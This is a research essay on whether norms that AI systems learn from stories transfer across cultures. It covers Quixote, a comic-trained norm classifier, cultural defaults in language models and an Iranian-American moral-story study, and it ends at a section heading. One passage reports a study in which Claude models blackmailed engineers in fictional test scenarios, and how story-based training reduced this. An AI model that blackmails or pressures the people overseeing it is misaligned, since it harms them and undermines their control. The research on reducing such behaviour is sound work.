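# Whether norms learned from one culture's narratives transfer to deployment in another

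## What would it mean for a norm learned from stories to transfer?

AI systems learn rules of conduct from their training text, which includes many stories. People then use these systems in societies whose rules may differ from those in the stories. Transfer means using what a system learned in one setting to judge or act in another. It is an open question how well this works for everyday rules, such as how to wait for service or what to do with a present.

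Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), which announced a story-learning system called Quixote, describes a robot that has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. It could rob the pharmacy and run, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line. A robot that counts only time and money would learn to rob the pharmacy. Quixote rewards the robot for behaving as the protagonist of a story would, so it learns to wait patiently in line and pay. Mark Riedl, one of the two researchers behind the system, said that AI had to "adopt the values of a particular society". This raises the question of transfer, because the society that told the stories need not be the one where the robot is used.

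Suppose the same robot is sent to a pharmacy where customers wait the way The Local's *Are Spaniards really that bad at queuing?* describes people waiting in Spanish offices and banks. Each new customer asks "¿Quién va el último?" ("Who is last?"), somebody answers, and the newcomer knows whom they follow and can wait anywhere in the room. The robot comes in and sees one woman at the counter and five people sitting down. It has learned to stand in line, so it stands behind the woman. When she leaves, it steps forward and jumps ahead of five people by doing what the stories rewarded. It also lets down the next customer, who asks who is last and needs the robot to answer.

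The rule "stand in line" misled the robot. A more general rule, "take your turn in order of arrival", holds in both pharmacies and would have led the robot to look for whoever came in before it. The general rule is the principle here, and the local way of carrying it out is the form. A story can supply the principle alone, as in "she waited her turn", which leaves readers to picture the form. It can also supply only the form, as in "he stood behind the last customer", which doesn't explain why he stood there. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, explains that people write for readers who share their background, so they leave out what everybody knows and prefer to tell what was out of the ordinary. A news story about a bank robbery covers what set that robbery apart, and a machine that read only such stories would never learn what all bank robberies have in common. Stories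 probably leave out the details of ordinary waiting for the same reason.

### Norms, values, laws and habits

A norm is a group's shared rule about what is acceptable in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms similarly and adds that all cultures appear to have them, though their content varies. What is acceptable can also depend on the situation within one culture. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying norms, gives the example of a Chilean norm that guests may arrive slightly late to a social gathering but not to a business meeting. The same list includes a Sudanese norm that guests should arrive at gatherings within five to ten minutes of the agreed time, out of respect for the host's preparations.

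Values are broader than norms. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) says that values transcend specific actions and situations, whereas norms usually refer to specific ones. Two societies can prize fairness equally and still queue differently. Laws are formal, whereas a norm can guide behaviour without being written down, although legislators sometimes write one down, as with the side of the road on which people drive. Robbing the pharmacy breaks both a law and a norm, while sitting down without asking who is last breaks only a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a habit, brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does but nobody does because they expect others to do it too.

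The word "norm" has a further ambiguity, which Cheng and colleagues also note. It can mean what a group expects of its members or what its members mostly do, and either can exist without the other. The Local mentions Spanish grandparents who slip to the front of a queue because they can get away with it. Counting how often this happens would not reveal whether the other customers approve. A norm can also be in force when hardly anyone acts on it. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms recounts Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, whose starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share a catch. Hiding makes sense only if the norm of sharing still influenced them.

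What people approve of is a better measure for judging a system's conduct than what they do, because the people it serves will object to what they disapprove of, even if they do it themselves. A mismatch is a judgment or action by the system that those people would call wrong under their own norms. Because the same behaviour can be acceptable in one society and condemned in another, checking a model for mismatches requires a common set of behaviours that people in many societies have judged, as *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) argues.

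### Stories, training text and defaults

A narrative is a text, fictional or not, about agents and the connected events they cause or undergo. Fables count, as do forum posts about rude customers. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) treat being a narrative as a matter of degree, so on their view there is no clean line between the stories in a body of text and the rest. They score passages on how much they feature events, agents and a setting. One sample passage, a few sentences about a nervous job interview, rates high on agents and events but low on setting, since it could take place in any room at any time.

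That matters because of how language models learn. A large language model first learns to predict words from a large body of text called a pretraining corpus. Dolma, the open corpus that Johnson and colleagues studied, contains more than 3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, news, encyclopedias, books and social media, almost all of it in English. Developers then usually apply fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Quixote learned from story plots that its makers had collected for the purpose, whereas the stories in a language model's training data are mixed in with guidebooks, etiquette manuals and complaints about tourists. If the model can correctly describe how Spaniards queue, it is hard to tell whether it learned this from stories.

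Whatever the source, a model has default norms, which it applies when nobody tells it which society it is in. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, wrote 9,261 everyday scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries and put them to three open models. When no country was named, the models' advice fitted the documented norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. But the default may not be simply American. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, examined what models assume about a user who has given no clue to their background. Most often the models declined to guess a country. When they did guess, they chose the United States most often, yet the same models mostly gave measurements in metric units,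 which Americans would not expect.

All of this work requires researchers to specify whose norms they are studying. A society here is the population whose norms they measure, usually a country, and it is a rough stand-in for a culture. Language is the other common stand-in. *CultureMINE* (2026) surveyed papers on improving the cultural abilities of language software and found that 72.8 percent used language as the main proxy for culture and 22.2 percent used a country or region.

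Countries and languages are both coarse stand-ins for culture. Nations are political units with many cultures inside them, and the name of a language usually refers to its standard variety, as Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) point out in *Culture is Not Trivia*. A medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, an example from *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026). Queueing customs don't match countries neatly either. People ask who is last in Havana as well as in Spain, and people in Spain also take numbered tickets at deli counters and post offices. In The Local's view, they have also become more willing to stand in line since the Covid-19 pandemic. A robot that knew only that it was in Spain would still have to check how people were queueing in a particular pharmacy.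 Researchers still use countries largely because national surveys make it feasible to cover many societies at once.

### Four things a test can measure

Someone who wants to find out whether the robot's language model is fit for the second pharmacy has at least four things to check.

- Knowledge: ask the model outright how customers wait in a Spanish pharmacy where people are sitting down.
- Default: describe the room without naming a country, and see what the model advises.
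- Adaptation, meaning a change in the model's judgment or behaviour towards the norms of the society it is serving: give the same description, add that the pharmacy is in Spain, and see whether the advice changes in the right direction.
- Action: send the robot in with a prescription and watch.

A model can get the first of these right and the rest wrong. It may explain "¿Quién va el último?" well when asked how Spaniards queue, but tell a customer who wants help collecting a prescription to join the line. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a case that involves no norm. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the knowledge, but asking in Japanese was not enough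 to elicit it.

Naming the place helps, but a model may still pick the right conduct from two options more often than it recommends it in its own words. When Arif and colleagues named the country and offered two courses of action, their three models picked the one that matched the documented norm 76 to 87 percent of the time. When the models wrote the advice themselves, it matched the norm in 58 to 75 percent of cases. Part of that gap is an artefact, because random guessing gets half of the two-option questions right. Still, someone who had tested the pharmacy model only with two-option questions would expect it to behave better than it did.

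The gap between what a model knows and what it does can be much larger. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected about 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories. For example, giving a man a green hat in China implies that his wife is unfaithful, while in Saudi Arabia the hat has good associations. The paper tested models by asking directly about each taboo and, separately, by making ordinary-sounding requests in which a careless answer would break it. With English questions, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo but broke it in 68 percent of cases, and recognised and respected it in 27 percent. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and well behind those in use in late 2026, so these figures are better evidence that recognising a taboo and respecting it are separate abilities than that the gap is still this wide.

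Miao and colleagues separated recognizing a user's country from acting on that knowledge. Their conversations contained hints about where the user came from, such as the name of a local shop, and they tested whether the model would answer in that country's units of measurement. They chose units because, unlike norms, these are fixed within a country. After one hint, the best models in each family named the right country around 80 percent of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. For the robot, this would mean hearing Spanish, seeing the sign over the door, and concluding that it is in Spain, but still standing behind the woman at the counter.

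Passing can also mislead. In about 1 percent of the cases that He and colleagues examined, GPT-4o-mini failed to recognise the taboo but gave a safe answer anyway. More often, a default happens to match the local norm. The line-forming robot would do well in any town where customers form lines, but this would not show whether it can adapt. Adaptation is visible only where the default and the local norm differ. This is presumably why, in Arif and colleagues' data, naming the country improved results only slightly for English-speaking countries but much more for the others, narrowing the gap between the two groups to 7–9 points.

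Action is the hardest of the four to test. Most studies use only written answers to realistic requests, whereas a robot in a shop also has to notice who is waiting, ask aloud and hear the reply. It is also unclear whether customers would hold the robot to their own rule or expect it to let every human go first. Cheng and colleagues distinguish norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system, and observe that people may expect more deference from a machine.

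### What can become of a norm in a new place

Sometimes the norm holds in both places. *In an online world, Cuba remains a stand-in-line society* (The Tico Times, 2015) reports that Cubans collectively scorn anyone who cuts in line, so a robot that learned from foreign stories not to cut in line would behave correctly in Havana.

A norm's principle can also transfer without its form. *Last in the line?!* (Mayoz, 2012) describes the Cuban queuing custom as an unwritten rule that guarantees people a turn in order of arrival, a principle most tourists would accept. In *Waiting in Lines in Cuba Causes Conflicts*, Fernandez describes watching some Australians act on that principle outside a Havana money exchange. They formed a line at the door while Cubans who had arrived before them waited elsewhere in the square. The Australians were willing to let those people go first and could not see the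 problem. A Cuban man tried to explain that later arrivals would join the visible line, eventually creating one queue for tourists and another for Cubans.

A model can also wrongly carry a norm over to another culture. In a scenario by Arif and colleagues, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented norm there is to put it aside and open it later. A model that has learned that people should open presents immediately, with visible delight, would give the host bad advice.

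The robot's failure of form can reasonably be distinguished from the Australians' mistake by whether the principle still determines what to do. Given "take your turn in order of arrival", the robot only has to find out who arrived when to know who goes to the counter next. "Treat the giver with respect" arguably holds in Indonesia too, but the host can't work out from it whether to unwrap the present. If principles that vague counted, every failure could be called a failure of form. Some cases will stay disputable, and two researchers could classify the same error differently without disagreeing about any fact.

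Finally, a system may miss a local norm because nothing it learned corresponds to it. In Havana, a newcomer joining a queue should ask who is last and also whom that person is behind, so that the order survives if that person leaves and doesn't return. Someone used to standing in line has no equivalent of the second question, and a tester with the same background probably wouldn't think to test for it.

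## How does a machine learn norms from stories?

Researchers were trying to teach machines social rules through stories well before today's language models. Riedl called the goal machine enculturation, meaning instilling social norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers so that they would relate to people more easily and avoid harming them or disrupting social life. He argued that nobody can write out all of a society's rules by hand, but a machine could learn them from "the collected works of fiction by different cultures and societies". Even light entertainment would help, because its heroes act out their culture's values in activities as mundane as eating at a restaurant.

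Most stories are hard for a machine to learn norms from, because they leave out what everybody knows and rarely label which characters behaved well. Early systems avoided these problems by using unusual stories. Quixote learned from plain accounts that crowd workers wrote on request, and a later classifier learned from a children's comic in which one boy always behaves well and another always behaves badly. Both systems are technically outdated, but they are simple enough to follow from start to finish, which makes it easier to see where one society's norms enter.

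### From stories to rewards

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, tested Quixote on a bank robbery, using 60 short stories from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The workers described how they thought a robbery would go, with John as the robber and Sally as the bank teller. They wrote in simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. In one story John enters the bank, shows Sally his gun and demands the money, and in the end a court convicts him. Asking for a typical robbery avoids the problem that people prefer to tell unusual stories.

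Software first groups sentences with similar meanings into clusters. Each cluster counts as one event, and sentences that fit no cluster drop out. A custom that only one storyteller mentioned would probably disappear at this stage as noise. The software then works out the possible orders of the events and which events are alternatives. Any sequence that fits these findings is a plot. The 60 stories yielded about 350,000 plots, most of which differ only slightly in the order of events.

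Next, Quixote has to connect the events with things that an agent can do. The storytellers knew nothing about the agent's world, which offers a fixed list of actions, each with a short label. Quixote turns every sentence and every label into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding up ready-made vectors for the words in it. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. The similarity between an event and an action is then

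sim(E, A) = (1 / n_E) × Σ cos(e, A), summed over the sentences e in E

Here E is the cluster of sentences in the event, n_E is the number of those sentences, and A is the vector of the action's label. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the formula gives the average closeness of the label to the sentences. An action matches an event if this average is above a threshold the designers choose.

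Quixote deletes story events that match none of the agent's actions. If a customer in a Spanish story asked who was last in line, and the agent had no action for asking, Quixote would delete that event from the plot.

The remaining plots go into a trajectory tree, in which every path from the top to a tip is one plot. Plots that begin alike share a trunk and separate where they differ. A made-up tree for two short robbery plots would look like this:

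```
John enters the bank
└─ John shows Sally his gun
   ├─ Sally gives John the money
   │  └─ John leaves the bank
   └─ Sally presses the alarm
      └─ The police arrest John
```

The agent learns through reinforcement learning: it tries actions many times and comes to prefer those that bring more reward. When an action moves the plot to the next event in the tree, the agent earns 2 points multiplied by the action's similarity to that event. It loses 1 point for every other action.

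Suppose that each match in this tree has a similarity of 0.75 and so earns 1.5 points. The plot in which John leaves with the money then earns 6 points. If Sally has to take the money out of the till first, a step missing from the tree, the total is 5, which is still worth having. This is how the agent fills gaps in the stories. If John instead walks in, opens the till himself, takes the money and leaves, the agent gains 1.5 points for his entrance and loses 3 for the rest, because none of those actions is the next event in the tree. (The real system also counts later rewards for less than earlier ones, which would not change the ranking here.)

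The tree also records how far the plot has progressed. Without that record, an agent that earned points for entering the bank could keep earning them by having John walk in and out.

### What Quixote learned in Robbery World

Harrison and Riedl's simulated bank, Robbery World, has two locations and 97 possible actions for John, Sally and the police. A single learner controls all the characters. Harrison and Riedl first trained it without stories. When they rewarded any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded only endings in which John left with the money, he walked in, opened the till, took the money and walked out without interacting with anyone. Neither sequence fits the workers' stories, where John always interacts with Sally or the police.

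When the researchers matched events to actions by hand, the learner acted out one of the plots. With automatic matching, the results depended heavily on the threshold for a match. At 0.8, only 3 plots remained, and the police took no part because none of their possible actions matched an event closely enough. At 0.7, there were 52 plots, and the learner behaved much as it had with the hand-made matches. At 0.6, there were 2,936 plots, but many of the matches were false. John earned points for showing Sally his gun at many stages of the story, and Quixote even matched "John sees Sally" to an action, although no action in the simulation corresponds to it.

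Harrison and Riedl count all of these runs, even the last, as consistent with the stories because the events in each follow a plot from the training set. Their test does not measure whether the conduct, in this case robbery, is acceptable. By most people's standards, the learner without stories behaved better when it had John arrested immediately. Quixote rewards conformity to whatever stories it receives. A forum post, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, quotes Riedl as saying that the system has not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories.

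This method is attractive for use in other cultures because nothing in the procedure is tied to one country, so stories from Jakarta should produce conduct that suits Jakarta. But an agent trained on only one society's stories has no guidance for behaving elsewhere. If the host in every training plot unwraps a present at once, the agent loses a point for putting it aside, the same penalty it would get for throwing it away. The reward captures the form of good conduct but not the principle behind it, so it penalizes another society's good manners as if they were rudeness.

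### Goofus and Gallant

A system that has learned to judge conduct in general might transfer to another culture better than one that has learned a tree of particular events. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, trained such a system on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Gallant behaves properly in everyday situations and Goofus behaves badly, so the examples are already labeled. Because the strip is for children, it also spells out rules that stories for adults leave unstated.

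The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They trained several programs on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best program, a 2018 language model called BERT, classified 61.4 percent of the test sentences correctly before training on the comic and 90.8 percent afterwards. Twenty people given the same task gave the same answers as the comic 81.8 percent of the time. BERT's higher score suggests that it partly learned this strip's particular idea of good behaviour.

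The model had learned more than the difference between pleasant and unpleasant wording. The same group released the material as a dataset in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025). They reported that an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier got only 62 percent right, against 94 percent for a newly trained BERT. Mixed cases remained hard to classify, such as one in which a boy apologises to his father for breaking a camera.

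The 2020 paper also tested the classifier on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, and on fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Doctor Who*. The researchers ran each test twice, first zero-shot, meaning with no training on the new material, and then after fine-tuning on some of it. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with the Matthews correlation coefficient in brackets, next to an estimate of the score from always guessing the more common class.

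| Test material | Always guessing the commoner class | Trained on the comic only | Fine-tuned on the new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | about 51% | 90.8% (0.82) | not applicable |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% (0.34) | 83.8% (0.54) |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 65.0% (0.38) | 87.4% (0.75) |

The estimates follow from the published figures. On *Plotto*, the comic-trained BERT correctly identified 53.5 percent of the sentences in one class, and 49.4 percent of the sentences it assigned to that class belonged there. These numbers fit an overall accuracy of 74.1 percent only if the class makes up about 26 percent of the test. A program that always chose the other class would therefore have been right about 74 percent of the time. Training on the comic raised BERT's accuracy on *Plotto* from 52.9 percent, but only to the level of such a program.

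The Matthews correlation is a better guide when one class dominates. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct calls in the two classes, and FP and FN are the two kinds of error, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 when a program's answers are unrelated to the right ones, however common either class is. By convention, a program that always gives the same answer scores 0. BERT's 0.34 on *Plotto* means some of what it learned from the comic carried over. An older type of neural network fine-tuned on *Plotto* reached a slightly higher accuracy of 74.8 percent but a Matthews correlation of only 0.10, so it did little more than give the common answer.

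### A new genre, the same society

These tests moved the classifier from a comic to pulp plots and science fiction, but the people who judged what was normal stayed much the same. US-based workers labelled the *Plotto* sentences, and the researchers followed a similar procedure for the science fiction. They asked the *Plotto* raters to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which is closer to asking what people do than what they approve of.

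The selection of sentences also made the tests easier. Five people judged each sentence. The researchers discarded a *Plotto* sentence if more than one rater dissented and a science fiction sentence if anyone did. This removed 345 of 900 sentences from the first set and 355 of 800 from the second. The raters nearly all agreed about the conduct that remained. The researchers had already cut *Plotto* from 1,462 plot ideas to 900 by removing overtly racist and misogynistic ones. That was reasonable, but it probably also removed many of the cases in which American norms had changed since 1928, which would have tested transfer between periods.

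Al Nahian and colleagues write that their models follow the "Western (specifically American) cultural norms inherent in these comics" and suggest retraining them on labelled examples from other societies. The high scores after fine-tuning are evidence that a model can learn a new set of labels, which is encouraging for retraining, but they do not show that the original norms hold elsewhere. Testing that would have required raters in several countries to judge the same sentences, so that the researchers could compare the classifier's judgments with each group's.

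### Using the classifier to shape conduct

Being able to classify sentences does not by itself make an agent behave well. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the classifier to influence agents as they learned. A prior here is a bias the agent has towards some actions before it learns anything about the task.

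The agents lived in three small text worlds, where they chose from a list of actions. In Superhero World, an agent could stop a bank robbery by beating up an informant and shooting the robber, or take longer and do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. In Clerk World, a post-office clerk earned points for stamping forms and missed out on some by stopping to help people. Playground World, about a sports team preparing for a game, was the most like the comic.

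For each action, the classifier read a description and produced one score for "normative" and another for "non-normative". The researchers tried three ways of using these scores:

- GG-pos multiplied the points from the task by the normative score.
- GG-mix multiplied them by the normative score minus the non-normative score, which can turn a reward into a penalty.
- GG-shaped left the task's points alone and used the same difference to adjust the agent's preference for each action just before it chose.

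In Superhero World, an ordinary agent learned to prefer the short, violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful one almost every time. GG-shaped favoured the peaceful route less consistently. In Clerk World, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone. This is expected, because they multiply the points earned in the task, and helping earned none. GG-shaped helped much more often, but it earned only about 40 percent of the best task score that the researchers observed. Societies may differ on how much task performance an agent should give up to follow norms.

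There are reasons to be cautious about these results. On average, the classifier had 0.35 confidence that annoying one's teammates was normative and 0.22 that it was not. The figures for helping teammates were almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.20. The classifier also rated walking south as more non-normative than normative. Wording also affected the results. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and with one of the three sets, GG-mix chose a mixture of peaceful and violent actions in Superhero World.

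The measure of success is also loose in places. Outside Superhero World, the paper counts an action as normative if it isn't needed for the task and doesn't make the task fail. Taken literally, that would include interrupting a teammate. The paper also gives the classifier's accuracy on new kinds of text without further training as 83 and 85 percent, but the 2020 results show scores that high only after fine-tuning.

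None of the three worlds was set in another society. Al Nahian and colleagues describe the environments as "tuned to Western ideals" and say they do not regard the comic's norms as universal. Their design would help with adaptation because the task and the norms provide separate signals. Developers could keep the post office and replace the classifier with one trained on another society's stories. They would still need a labeled collection of those stories, and Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that such collections are uncommon.

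Even with labels, it may be unclear which principle a story teaches. For the 2025 dataset, Al Nahian and colleagues recruited people from English-speaking countries only and asked them to match panels of the comic to principles from a fixed list. Agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For example, Gallant could be showing responsibility or obedience when he studies before watching television, and these lead to different conduct in a household where nobody has told him to study. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose two principles for each panel. In a sample of 100, human reviewers accepted at least one of its choices 93 percent of the time and both 61 percent of the time. Earlier systems had needed people or a comic strip to provide this kind of label.

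### Learning norms by predicting text

Today's language models learn norms from stories without anyone marking which character behaved well. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, and norms affect which words come next. After a sentence about a man who pushes past an old woman to the front of a queue, an angry remark is more likely than a word of thanks. A model that predicts the angry remark has learned something about the norms of queueing.

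Developers then shape the model's conduct more directly in post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers. This work "does not begin from a blank slate", according to *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026).

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral distinctions inside seven base models, which had only been pretrained, and compared these models with their post-trained versions. They used a theory from psychology that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of the five, they gave a model short descriptions of violations and recorded its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activity for other descriptions from the average for these violations to get a direction in that space of numbers. They then checked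 whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty, for example, lay further along the loyalty direction than other posts.

They did in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, though in some only weakly. Post-training strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model family. Pushing a model's internal activity along one of the directions also changed its answers to a moral questionnaire. The evidence for everyday norms is indirect, because Yu and colleagues used breaches of ordinary social convention as the neutral baseline against which moral content had to stand out. Queue-jumping and bad table manners are closer to that baseline than to the five foundations.

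Researchers can also elicit moral judgments from base models without labelled examples. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used an algorithm that searches for a set of answers that fit together well according to the model itself. Among the moral frameworks they tested, the method brought its largest relative gains on justice and commonsense morality. However, a set of judgments can be perfectly consistent and still not fit the society where the model is deployed.

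Developers have gone back to teaching with stories, now without labels. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. They concluded that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves, most likely learned from science fiction, where safety training had left gaps. So they had a model write new stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A base model trained on these stories and then on ordinary conversations misbehaved significantly less often in the tests than one trained on the conversations alone. Training on a larger collection of such stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from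 65 to 19 percent.

That is direct evidence that stories can change how a modern model acts in situations the stories do not describe, although the norms were one company's rules for an AI rather than a society's customs. In another of their experiments, training on examples in which the assistant simply refrained from misconduct lowered the rate from 22 to 15 percent. When more of the examples included the assistant's reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. If everyday norms work the same way, a story that explains why a customer waits her turn would prepare a model for an unfamiliar pharmacy better than one that only shows her standing in line.

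## Do readers in different cultures take the same lesson from a story, and do models?

Readers can draw different lessons from the same story. In one of Aesop's fables, a hard-working ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. Wu and Piper (2026) point out in *Lessons Without Borders* that one reader may conclude that hard work pays off, while a more collectivist reader may conclude that those who have plenty should share. A model trained on the fable could learn either norm.

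Culture might influence the lesson people draw from a story they have just read. It might also determine which stories they already know, and so which ones come to mind in a new situation. Researchers studied these remembered stories in an experiment in Iran and the United States.

### The wrestler who lost on purpose

In a story well known in Iran, Pourya Vali was the most famous wrestler of his time and was known for never losing. On the morning of a match, he went to a mosque and overheard his young opponent's mother praying that her son would win so he could buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali lost the match on purpose.

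Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, tested whether the story guides Iranians in situations it does not describe. No participant was shown the original. Each read one of four new versions about an athlete called Ali, chose whether he should win or lose, and named any story the situation brought to mind. The 364 Iranians were studying at the University of Tehran or preparing for university. The 48 Americans were Northwestern University undergraduates, who read translations with names and sports familiar to them, such as Andrew and tennis.

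The table shows the share who thought the athlete should lose and how many Iranians recalled Pourya Vali. The recall figure comes from Dehghani's doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009).

| Change to the original story | Iranians who recalled it | Iranians who chose losing | Americans who chose losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface: Ali plays ping-pong, and his opponent needs the prize to get married | 66% | 83% | 7% |
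| Structure: Ali wrestles, but the mother wants the prize spent on expensive clothes for her | 56% | 65% | 0% |
| Surface and structure: ping-pong and expensive clothes | 51% | 82% | 0% |
| Roles: Ali is the challenger, and the mother prays that the champion will keep his status | 43% | 68% | 0% |

Dehghani and colleagues explain the Iranian answers by analogy. Gentner (2025), who also worked on the Iranian study, describes the steps of this kind of reasoning in *Analogy*. A new situation first reminds a person of an old one, which is called retrieval. The person then matches people and things in the two situations by the roles they play, so Ali corresponds to Pourya Vali and the other ping-pong player to the young wrestler. Whatever the old story has and the new one lacks, in this case the decision to lose, becomes a suggestion for the new one. Finally, the person checks whether the suggestion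 makes sense there.

Two situations have surface similarity when they share details, such as wrestling or a mosque. They have structural similarity when the same relations hold between different things, for instance when a champion can give up some of his status to help someone in need. Surface similarity mostly determines whether people think of an old case. Gentner describes a study in which people had to argue persuasively about situations that resembled the plots of films they had seen. 70 percent used the film when the details were also similar, and 30 percent did when they were not. Structural similarity matters more for what people then infer. In the terms of the pharmacy example, structure is close to the principle of a norm, and surface details are closer to its form.

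The Iranian answers mostly fit this account. Participants more often said Ali should lose when only surface details had changed than when the mother wanted clothes or the roles were swapped. Of those who mentioned a structural similarity to Pourya Vali, 92 percent thought Ali should lose, while 71 percent of those who mentioned a structural difference thought he should win. An Iranian who applies the story to ping-pong has learned something more general from it than a rule about wrestlers.

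When both surface and structure had changed, the analogy with Pourya Vali should have given the least support for losing, yet 82 percent of participants chose to lose. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that this version reminded people of other stories that praise sacrifice, including one about a running match. Many participants did name such stories, but the theory had not predicted that they would.

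### How much was due to the stories?

The difference between the two countries is huge, but it is weak evidence about the effect of stories. Only about 12 Americans read each version, so the 7 percent was probably one person. Almost no American wanted the athlete to lose, so the share who did could hardly fall further when the prize was for clothes instead of a wedding. The American answers therefore can't show whether people who don't know Pourya Vali would also find the clothes a worse reason to lose. Dehghani and colleagues calculate that an equally large American group would have been very unlikely to show the Iranian pattern, but this calculation relies on the answers of these 48 students.

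The choice of stories also made a difference between Iranians and Americans more likely. The researchers asked 199 Iranians to list moral stories and chose from those mentioned most often, all of which praised sacrifice. They did not include a story that Americans know and Iranians don't. Iranians might value sacrifice for reasons other than the stories, and tell the stories because they value it. The researchers themselves suggest that Americans might have been following a different value, observing the rules of the game.

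The same participants answered questions about two other Iranian stories, which help separate the explanations. One is about Hossein, a boy who blew himself up under an Iraqi tank to save part of a city. When only surface details were changed, 50 percent of Iranians and 33 percent of Americans chose sacrifice. In the version with a structural change, the boy could warn his commander, who could then order a strike on the tanks, and the shares fell to 32 and 17 percent. The drop was nearly the same in both countries, although the American figures come from too few people to be reliable. This suggests that some Iranians changed their answer simply because the sacrifice had become less necessary, an explanation that doesn't require them to have drawn an analogy with a remembered story.

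The second story, from a schoolbook, is about a farmer who finds a railway line blocked by a landslide, sets his coat on fire and stands in the path of a train to stop it. Dehghani considers this the cleanest test because all Iranian children read the same version in third grade. When only surface details changed, 83 percent of Iranian participants thought the man should risk his life. The figure was 56 percent when the station manager could reroute the train and the risk would bring the man fame and perhaps a cash prize, and 47 percent when the surface details changed as well. The American figures for the same three versions were 46, 37 and 48 percent. These could have risen or fallen substantially but showed no clear trend, so the Iranian decline is better evidence than the first story provides that the remembered story mattered.

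People who knew a story did not always apply its lesson. In the version of the war story with only surface changes, 93 percent of Iranians recalled Hossein, but only half thought the boy should sacrifice himself. A model that can retell a society's best-known stories may likewise be poor at predicting what people in that society would approve of.

Dehghani built the theory into a program called MoralDM. It received each story as logical statements, including what the hero intended. For a new case, the program retrieved a similar story and copied the hero's choice if the intentions in the two had the same moral value. Otherwise it chose whatever benefited the main character most. With the three Iranian stories in memory, MoralDM chose sacrifice after surface changes and self-interest after structural ones. Without them it always chose self-interest. The same reasoning procedure therefore gave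 different moral advice depending on which stories it had stored. The program was cruder than the people it modelled, since most Iranians still favoured losing the wrestling match after the structural change.

Iranians and Americans may still agree about most everyday conduct. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) had 25 staff members at two Tehran hospitals rate short scenarios from an American study, such as lying, taking something or lending money to a struggling friend. Experts considered only 4 of the 150 scenarios incompatible with Iranian culture. The ratings reflected the same three underlying factors as in the American study: whether an act broke a norm, whether it was intentional and how much emotion it aroused. This means the ratings were related to one another in similar ways in both studies,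 but two societies could share that pattern and still disagree about whether a particular act is wrong.

### The same plots in 14 languages

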